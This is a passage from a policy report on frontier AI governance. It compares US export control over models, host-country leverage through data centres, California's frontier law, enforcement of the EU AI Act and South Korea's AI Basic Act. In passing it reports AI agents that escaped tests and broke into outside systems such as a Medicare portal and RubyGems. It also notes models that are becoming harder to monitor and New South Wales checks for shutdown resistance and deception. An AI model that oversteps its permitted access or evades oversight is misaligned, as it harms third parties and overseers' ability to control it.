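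Richardson and colleagues distinguish claiming jurisdiction over a site from controlling it. Whether a government can make a foreign site hand over data or stop a job depends on whether it can enforce the order, whether the company cooperates, and what agreements it has with other governments. They expect Washington would usually have to negotiate with the host country.

In June the US government turned its claim of authority over the models into control within hours, because it gave the order to a company in the United States that could disable the models itself and chose to comply. A US order for Amazon to stop running an Australian hospital's systems in Sydney would be much harder to carry out. The Australian government could forbid Amazon to obey, and Amazon has staff and property in both countries, so both governments could put pressure on it.

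How exposed a host is therefore depends on both the model and the operator.

| What the host wants to keep running | How Washington could try to stop it | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| A closed American model, in any data centre | Order the developer to withdraw it | Use another model and ask for an exemption |
| An open-weight model in a data centre run by an American company | Order the operator to stop serving it | Move the model to a local operator |
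| An open-weight model in a data centre run by a local company | Refuse new chips and technical support | Keep using the chips it already has |

A host country that wants a dependable fallback should care who operates its data centres, not only how many it has. Yet just 11% of investment has a confirmed domestic operator. Local operators still depend on American hardware, since every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

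### Dependence, and whether a developer would lobby for its host

Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, argue that the suspension demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. They start with a 2025 cyberattack in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used a Claude coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They think cyber defenders will increasingly need comparable models, which Washington has shown it can withdraw without notice.

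Other countries cannot realistically build their own frontier models. The cost of the final training run for such a model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to negotiate guarantees of access, store open-weight models locally and keep enough chips to run them. They want domestic compute as insurance and see Britain's remaining exposure as mainly a diplomatic problem.

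Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge generalising from a single case. The claim that national defence needs frontier models is also less certain than the claim that Washington can withdraw them. Most successful attacks still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which weaker models can help to fix.

Egan responds to the concern about dependence by arguing that a developer with gigawatts of equipment in a country would lobby Washington on that country's behalf. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would lose money by withdrawing, but reply that the US government overrode this kind of commercial interest in June 2026.

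But the episode doesn't refute Egan's argument. Anthropic had lost its best products in every market, including its home market, so it already had a very strong reason to lobby. It succeeded within 18 days, after strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic was also apparently building no data centres of its own abroad, so no foreign host had the kind of site her argument depends on.

A host country would matter more if Washington barred foreigners from using a model but the developer could keep serving Americans. The developer would lose its foreign sales of that model, but it could use the same chips abroad to run models that were not restricted. That limits how much an inference site adds to the developer's reasons to lobby.

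A training site would be more exposed. Under an order like June's, a developer could need a licence to send a restricted model's weights to Australia, or to let Australian staff work on them. If it could not get one, it might have to stop work on its most important model. It would lobby for an exemption, and Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people Commerce exempted. But a developer that foresaw the problem would have a good reason to train at home, which would leave Australia without the site.

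A future restriction could test the two views if Washington lifted it for some countries before others. If Egan is right, large hosts should regain access sooner than equally close allies without frontier sites. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right that access depends on diplomacy, hosting should make little difference among countries with similar security ties. The fairest comparison would be between two Five Eyes members, such as Australia and Canada if only Australia hosted frontier training. Comparing either with the UAE would confuse the effect of compute with the effects of military bases and investment.

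The order in which countries regained access would not be enough evidence on its own, because Washington might favour a host for other reasons. Licence applications, lobbying disclosures or official emails would have to show that a developer asked for an exception for a particular country and gave its data centre there as a reason. The evidence would be stronger if officials had first refused the host's own diplomats and then agreed when the developer asked.

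### What brings a developer under California's law

The US government could act quickly against Anthropic because it is an American company. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has its own frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Regardless of where a developer is headquartered, the act as enacted in 2025 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

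Under these definitions, the amount of compute matters, but not where the chips are, where the company is based or how much it sells in California. A developer that trained its models in Australia would owe California the same reports as one that trained them in Texas. California's courts would still need some connection with the company, which an office or sales to Californians might provide. A headquarters in the state makes the law easier to enforce, because the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation, does not have to pursue the company abroad.

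Large developers must publish a safety framework and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. California therefore gets by law some of the information that Egan proposes that Australia bargain for. But most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. The law also gives a foreign country that hosts the compute no right to see the reports.

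## The European Union: rules backed by a large market

Like California, the European Union (EU) regulates frontier developers regardless of where their chips are. But none of these developers has its headquarters in the EU, so the EU's influence over them comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer that sells a very powerful model in the EU must assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer that does not comply or order its model off the market.

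The EU's law covers every company that sells in its market, while a host can bargain only with companies that want its sites. The law therefore avoids Toby Walsh's objection to Australia's memorandum, that making one developer's models safe would not be enough. The Commission sent its first formal questions under the Act to Chinese companies as well as American ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

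The EU also has powers that similar governments lack. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law. The EU was the only jurisdiction that legally required developers to evaluate their models, and it did so without having attracted a frontier training site.

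### When EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her account, EU rules spread abroad when the market is large, the regulators are capable, the standards are strict, the customers cannot move away, and firms find it costly to vary the product by region.

The EU meets the first condition for most products, since few companies can afford to give up so many customers. The case is slightly weaker for frontier AI because developers are short of inference compute. A developer that left Europe could use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere, whereas a carmaker would be left with unsold cars. The developer would still lose its European customers to rivals, though, and the shortage may not last. A country with a smaller market would have more reason to fear that developers would leave.

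The EU's regulators have strong legal powers but few staff. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission had announced in July that it would add 38 people. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says this is nowhere near enough. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

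The standards are strict on paper, at least for frontier models. But the EU has shelved separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. It is also uncertain whether the Commission will use its full powers against American companies.

A market has its clearest advantage over a host country on the fourth condition. Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can leave a strict jurisdiction for a lenient one. Training compute is like capital in this respect. A developer that dislikes Finland's conditions can train in Texas instead, but its Finnish customers will still be in Finland.

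Researchers disagree most about the fifth condition. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that AI rules will spread less easily than the EU's data-protection law did. That law made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, after which they had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and, at little extra cost, give the full risk documentation only to its European customers. The opposing argument is that the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

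Each argument holds for some of the duties. A developer that tests a model for European regulators has also tested the same model it sells in Brazil, and it cannot protect only the European copies of its weights from theft. But it can switch on filters like Anthropic's July classifier only in some countries. It can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

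In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They tentatively expected parts of it to spread, especially through large American companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The EU has since postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Their main prediction is therefore still untested. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier safety, were not in the Commission's 2021 draft.

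Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act. California's law partly overlaps with the Act, but the two laws define the harms differently, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite.

### Duties that do not depend on where the training happened

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

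The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 60,000 H100 chips in Heim and colleagues' example would pass the EU's threshold in nine days. Providers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse them;
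- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Nemko Digital's *eu ai act enforcement starts with ai lab security requests* also lists a duty to protect physical infrastructure, which is particularly relevant to hosting because a European regulator can ask how well a developer guards a data centre in Texas.

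Releasing a model with open weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that Europe could use the appeal of its market to make open-weight developers release their models more responsibly. That influence has to take effect before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to show providers how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The commitments companies make by signing it include reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

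Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta gained little by refusing, because the Act still applies to it and it has to show compliance another way.

### The first four months of enforcement

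The Commission could not investigate or fine these providers until August 2026, a year after their duties began.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 10 August | Detailed rules on evaluating models and imposing fines take effect |
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
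| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it could recall models in extreme cases |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents |
| 24 November | Both companies' replies reach the Commission |
| 4 December | The press reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

In one set of August requests, the European Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

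The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", but answering was mandatory. A provider of a general-purpose model that ignores a request, or answers it inaccurately, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

The Act soon proved useful for getting answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and followed up with formal requests. Australia's government was also unhappy with what OpenAI had told it, but could only complain, publish the correspondence and invite the company to a hearing.

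In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

| Question | Voluntary agreements in Australia and Britain | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that choose to sign | Every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market |
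| What if a developer does not answer? | The government can complain | The Commission can impose a fine |
| Can officials test the model? | If the developer allows it | The Commission can require access for an evaluation |
| Can they stop its sale? | No | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |
| What had happened by 4 December 2026? | Britain had tested many unreleased models and found dozens of flaws | Companies had answered questions, but no compulsory evaluation was publicly known |

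The last row counts in favour of the voluntary approach, although Britain started almost three years earlier. The rules that took effect on 10 August cover how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If the Commission uses these rules, the EU could have a legal right to much of what developers give Britain voluntarily.

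A recall would be the strongest measure. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider could say it had shut down the model and switched to another (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He suggests that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

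By 4 December the Commission had not imposed a fine or opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Models that are still in testing

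Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted these questions. The agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, focused on when a company puts something on sale.

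The Commission reads it more broadly and says the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Regnier has said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

The exemption itself gives some support for this, since it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a test stopped being a laboratory exercise when the agent reached somebody else's server. A developer would reply that it never meant to test anything there. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

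The answer matters a great deal for the comparison with hosting, because Egan's proposed contract for Australia would cover internal models, the ones Egan is most concerned about. If a court accepted the narrow reading, a developer could keep such a model off the EU market for months and have no obligations to the Commission for it during that time.

### Five months to reach Mythos

A large market helps little when a developer is not selling to it, as Anthropic's Mythos models show. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that spoke to Politico, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and that agency had not been able to test it.

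In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubted whether the EU had any authority over the model. The Act can apply when people in the EU use an AI system's output, but CMS found it unclear whether that would include someone using a model blocked in Europe to attack European software. Anthropic could also have relied on the research exemption.

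So the Commission had to lobby for access to Mythos, and in May it sent officials to San Francisco, partly on behalf of European companies that wanted to find flaws in their own systems. The White House had just rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Around the end of the month, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They still had to settle the terms, including how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

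The American export order in June complicated the talks further. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was by then also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

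The EU got access to the model about five months after Britain, despite having a much larger market and a binding law. European agencies had neither the British institute's testing record nor its existing relationship with Anthropic. The market may have helped, because Anthropic had many European customers, but Anthropic offered access more than two months before the Commission could have fined it. Hosting a data centre would not obviously have helped, since the White House was objecting to foreign use of the model on security grounds.

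### What developers have changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' attacks before announcing them publicly, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. This is the best evidence that the Act has influenced developers. Officials called the briefings voluntary, but both companies had signed the code, the reporting duty had applied for almost a year, and the Commission was about to gain the power to fine them. Australia, which had no such law, heard about the intrusion into its Medicare portal 83 days after it happened.

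But the reporting was patchy. OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in November that companies did send incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

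It is harder to find a case where the EU's rules changed a model. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, points out that Anthropic's handling of Mythos matched the EU's guidance on risk, which recommends releasing in stages, vetting users and watching for misuse. But Anthropic said it was worried about cyberattacks, a worry it would have had without the Act. It also chose mostly American organisations for the first stage, which suggests that European regulators were not its main audience. No developer is publicly known to have postponed a frontier model or added a particular safeguard because the Commission required it.

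That could change once the Commission has assessed the November replies, because it asked the companies what they had altered. Their answers may still not prove cause and effect. For example, OpenAI added monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, and it would have had strong reasons to do so even if the Commission had not written to it.

### Pressure from Washington

The Commission's willingness to fine American companies depends partly on how it expects the American government to respond. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law for digital markets. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could lead to a similar dispute, and any American tariffs that followed would hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with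 AI.

An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers because Europe depends heavily on American technology. Such hesitation works against Bradford's third condition, because a strict rule has little effect if developers expect the regulator to back down. Leicht goes further, according to Schwab and colleagues, arguing that EU rules could once spread abroad because few politicians paid attention to them, but that AI is now too prominent for that.

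The pressure may ease. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the Financial Times reported that the EU was trying again to negotiate global AI rules, according to Uuk. But Trump remained president, and the Commission had yet to make the first decision that would test his reaction.

### Whether more compute would help

Europe has little AI compute for a market of its size. At the beginning of 2026, it had about one-eleventh as many H100-equivalent chips in operation as the United States. If the United States has about three-quarters of the world's known AI compute, Europe's share is about 6 or 7%. This is a rough estimate because it combines two different counts.

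In April 2025 the Commission set out plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, to let European companies and researchers train very large models. If they used Nvidia's GB300 chips, each would be about as large as the first phase of Stargate UAE, and all five together would match its full one-gigawatt cluster.

The gigafactories would add little to the EU's influence over American developers, because they are meant to support European ones. OpenAI would not lose a training site if it quarrelled with the Commission. The plan also relies on American chips. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that it is hard to see how the gigafactories could succeed if the United States limited exports of those chips or insisted that American companies run the data centres.

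More compute could still make the EU bolder. The official who admitted that the Commission might hold back also said that Europe would have more influence over AI safety if it built its own technology. If European hospitals and banks could fall back on capable models running in Europe, a threat to withdraw American services would be less frightening. But a fallback needs a good model and enough chips for inference, and a government can arrange both without hosting frontier training.

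Hosting that training would help the EU in one way, by making developers' claims easier to check. The Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves, and in November an open letter from civil-society groups and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. If a developer trained in Finland, officials could compare its claims about compute with the operator's records and the site's power use. The AI Office can already inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, according to Mondaq, but it could not easily inspect a site in Texas.

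The Commission needs access to a model itself to learn how it behaves, and the Act already allows it to demand that access for any model on the EU market. A host therefore has no need to offer power and land in exchange. The exception is an unreleased model, if the courts decide that the Act does not cover it. A training contract could then give the EU tests and incident reports that it could not obtain through its market power, provided that the developer still wanted to train in Europe on those terms.

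## South Korea and other smaller markets that write rules

Developers put up with the EU's rules because its market is too valuable to leave. Janet Egan doubts that Australia could make developers accept its rules in the same way, and says it could write excellent rules that had no effect on how AI develops. South Korea is the best test of her claim. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only South Korea and the EU had passed their own binding duties for providers of general-purpose models.

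### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy and finance, the labelling of AI-generated content, and the safety of very powerful models.

The safety duties are in Article 32. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and report to the science minister on what it has done. But the duties apply only to a system that meets three conditions at once, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains:

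- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

When the Act took effect in January, the government believed that no model in the world met these conditions. The compute threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. More models will exceed it as data centres grow, but the other two conditions leave the ministry considerable discretion. As long as the ministry maintains that no model qualifies, Article 32 imposes no obligations on any frontier developer.

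Schwab and colleagues also found that the Act does not name catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, and that it created no channel for reporting serious incidents. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Korean government website instead of the Medicare portal, the Act alone would not have required OpenAI to report it promptly. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a further rule for developers above the compute threshold, which might fill part of this gap. It is also unclear whether the Act requires testing. According to the study's abstract, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but according to its detailed findings, Article 30 of the Korean law does so too.

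Like the EU's AI Act, the Korean law doesn't depend on where a developer keeps its chips. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. To give officials somebody to deal with, it requires large foreign companies without an address or office in the country to appoint a local representative. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, lists four criteria, any one of which is enough:

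- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services;
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine for certain breaches of the Act.

The representative submits the company's safety results to the ministry, and the law treats the representative's breaches as the company's own.

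The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and The Korea Herald reports that officials would impose it only on a company that ignored an order to correct a breach. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is a flat 20 million won, about $13,600 at the exchange rate in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The EU's maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is at least €15 million. South Korea also promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions, so no developer could have been fined by December 2026.

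### How foreign developers responded

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign company to have completed the process of naming a representative, one of the easiest duties a law can impose. The news article *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026) reports that Google had applied and was supplementing its application, while OpenAI had not finished registering. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delay and urge them to register.

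People in the industry offered two explanations. The companies had been discussing the Act with officials since before it took effect, so a formal contact seemed less urgent to them. Some may also have been waiting to see whether parliament would pass a bill, introduced in May, that would require foreign companies to name their Korean subsidiaries as representatives where possible.

None of these companies is known to have left South Korea over the Act, and no developer is known to have changed a model or delayed a release because of it. Egan would predict this, though the grace period makes it a weak test. A separate consumer law may provide a better one. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission has told large overseas platforms, including OpenAI and Google, to appoint representatives by 21 January 2027, and those that fail to may face immediate investigation (Lee, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI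 face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). If OpenAI meets that deadline after putting off the AI Basic Act's requirement, the difference in enforcement probably explains why.

The Act may burden Korean companies more than foreign ones, since a start-up whose customers are all in Korea cannot threaten to leave. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that in a survey of 101 local AI start-ups, 98% had no system for complying with the Act.

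### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

South Korea's law is unusual because most smaller markets have chosen guidance instead. Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as a middle power only if no developer based there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada stay in the group because their main developers, Mistral and Cohere, appear to have trained no model that large.

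Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of these jurisdictions. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, and they asked outside experts to check the results.

The 101 documents reviewed contained 382 relevant provisions. Only 20 of the documents were binding law, and 181 of the provisions were recommendations, 126 of which came from bodies with no power to enforce them. Very few binding duties applied to the companies that build models. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were in binding law. Nine of the 27 provisions on incident reporting were aimed at model providers, and only three of those nine were in force as binding law, all of them from the EU.

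These counts may understate the influence of some governments. Japan has no binding law of the kind the study looked for, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study examined texts rather than how companies behave, so it cannot show how often they follow guidance or ignore a law.

That also limits how far the study can address Anton Leicht's criticism of middle-power regulation. He argues, in the study's summary, that trying to constrain frontier development through domestic rules was always of marginal use and now does harm, so middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that nobody could judge this from the published record, because existing surveys listed countries' policies without showing what duties those policies imposed and on whom.

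Their findings partly support him, since most of the duties they found apply to companies that use AI or to public authorities, and few apply to developers. They are more hopeful about the future, arguing that countries can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty. But Leicht's claim is about whether such laws would change what developers do, and counting provisions doesn't show whether they would. South Korea's experience is more direct evidence, and so far it supports his claim.

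### When a developer would leave

Egan's claim is easier to test as a calculation. A developer that must either obey a country's rule or leave will obey if

profit from the market > cost of compliance + cost of the precedent

The cost of the precedent is what the developer expects to lose if other governments see it give in and demand the same. It can exceed the cost of compliance, because a developer that accepts inspections from one small country may soon have to accept them from twenty more.

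If a rule costs $50 million a year to obey, and the developer puts the cost of setting a precedent at another $100 million a year, the developer would stay in any market that earned it more than $150 million a year. These figures and those in the table are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

That calculation assumes that the developer earns nothing from the computing capacity it frees by leaving. When compute is scarce, leaving costs it only the difference in profit. If customers elsewhere would bring in 90% as much, the condition becomes

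10% of the profit from the market > cost of compliance + cost of the precedent

| Market | Annual profit | Gain from staying if the chips would stand idle | Gain from staying if they would earn 90% as much elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | $9.85 billion | $850 million |
| Medium | $1 billion | $850 million | −$50 million |
| Small | $100 million | −$50 million | −$140 million |

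When compute is scarce, the profit needed to keep the developer in a market rises from $150 million to $1.5 billion. The large market can still impose the rule, but the medium one no longer can. Egan said on The Joe Walker Podcast that companies may not need to serve Australia at all if there is not enough compute to go around. Leicht likewise warns that exporters could move limited capacity to uses they consider more important, such as training runs or customers at home.

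The 90% figure probably overstates the long-term danger. Customers who switch to a rival may not come back when the shortage ends, and a developer that leaves a country loses what it spent building a business there. A chip shortage would also matter less if the rule covered a product that needed little compute.

The Korean case shows that a developer could also stay in the market and break the rule, which it will do if the penalty it expects is smaller than the cost of obeying. A $13,600 fine is less than a company might pay a law firm to act as its representative, so money alone gives it little reason to hurry. South Korea could raise the fine, but no country can effectively threaten a developer with a loss greater than the value of staying in its market, because the developer would do better to leave.

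The training site Egan proposes would add to what the developer loses by leaving. Scaling up the Carnegie researchers' model gave a rough cost of $16 billion for a year's delay to a three-gigawatt cluster, which is more than the annual profit from even the large market in the table. A small country with such a site could then impose stricter rules than the developer would accept just to keep its customers there, though only on the developer that built the site.

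### What a smaller market can still do

A rule costs little to obey if developers already follow it elsewhere. Suppose the small market in the table copies a rule that a larger jurisdiction already enforces, so compliance costs an extra $5 million and sets no new precedent. Staying is then worth $95 million to the developer, or $5 million if its chips could earn 90% as much elsewhere. South Korea's compute threshold works this way, because a developer that tracks its training compute for California already knows which models pass 10²⁶ operations. But a copied rule adds little to safety if the developer was already obeying the original, though it can give local officials their own reports and a right to ask questions.

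A country that copies another's law can still struggle to pass it. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Chile's government had closely modelled its AI bill on the EU's AI Act. Companies, academics and civil-society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not backed it.

Smaller markets could also act together. On the table's figures, two small markets with the same rule would be worth $200 million to the developer, enough to outweigh the $150 million cost if one set of paperwork satisfied both. If the chips could earn 90% as much elsewhere, it would take 16 such markets. Their governments would also have to agree on what to regulate, which may be harder. Schwab and colleagues found four different approaches to loss of control:

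- ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates say AI should not harm or deceive people on its own initiative;
- New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and real-time off switches;
- India wants a human to approve critical actions;
- the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable.

A company could satisfy one of these and fail another.

Outside the EU, the closest example of joint rule-making is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, and eight of the jurisdictions in the study negotiated or signed it. But it covers AI systems in general and places no specific duty on the developers of general-purpose models. Even a strong joint rule might not stop frontier development. Leicht points out that the United States and China would still have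 their home markets, although he thinks investors would be less ambitious if much of the world restricted AI.

Governments can also protect people by regulating how businesses use AI, without changing how developers train it. Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves, according to an expert the researchers interviewed. The recommendation worked without a new AI law because the businesses were in Chile and already dealt with the agency. Such a rule would not have affected the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because no Australian business had deployed it.

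Public purchasing gives governments another source of influence. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete checks before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment that covers whether an AI system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception. Refusing to buy from one supplier is a more believable threat than closing the whole market, because the government can buy from a competitor and the public can keep using the product. But the supplier may refuse to sell if the tests cost more than the contract is worth. These rules also apply only to products offered to the state, so a developer could leave out its internal models.

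### Laws that Australia, Canada and Britain did not pass

Three countries considered broader laws but had not passed them by December 2026. Canada came closest with its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the larger bill containing it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect another general AI law, because the government now prioritizes commercial development. The expert also said Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the main frontier developers have not signed it.

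In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to pass legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill as they tried to align with the Trump administration on AI. Britain continued to rely on voluntary testing. In October 2026 it proposed adding inspections of AI companies to a cyber-security bill.

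In 2024 Australia consulted on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, then chose to rely mainly on its existing laws and regulators. When Anthony Albanese announced the Australian Standards in July 2026, he said trying to legislate for every risk would create "the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether", according to BowerGroupAsia's *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards*. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that in the same speech he warned against leaving national security to "the control of foreign monopolies".

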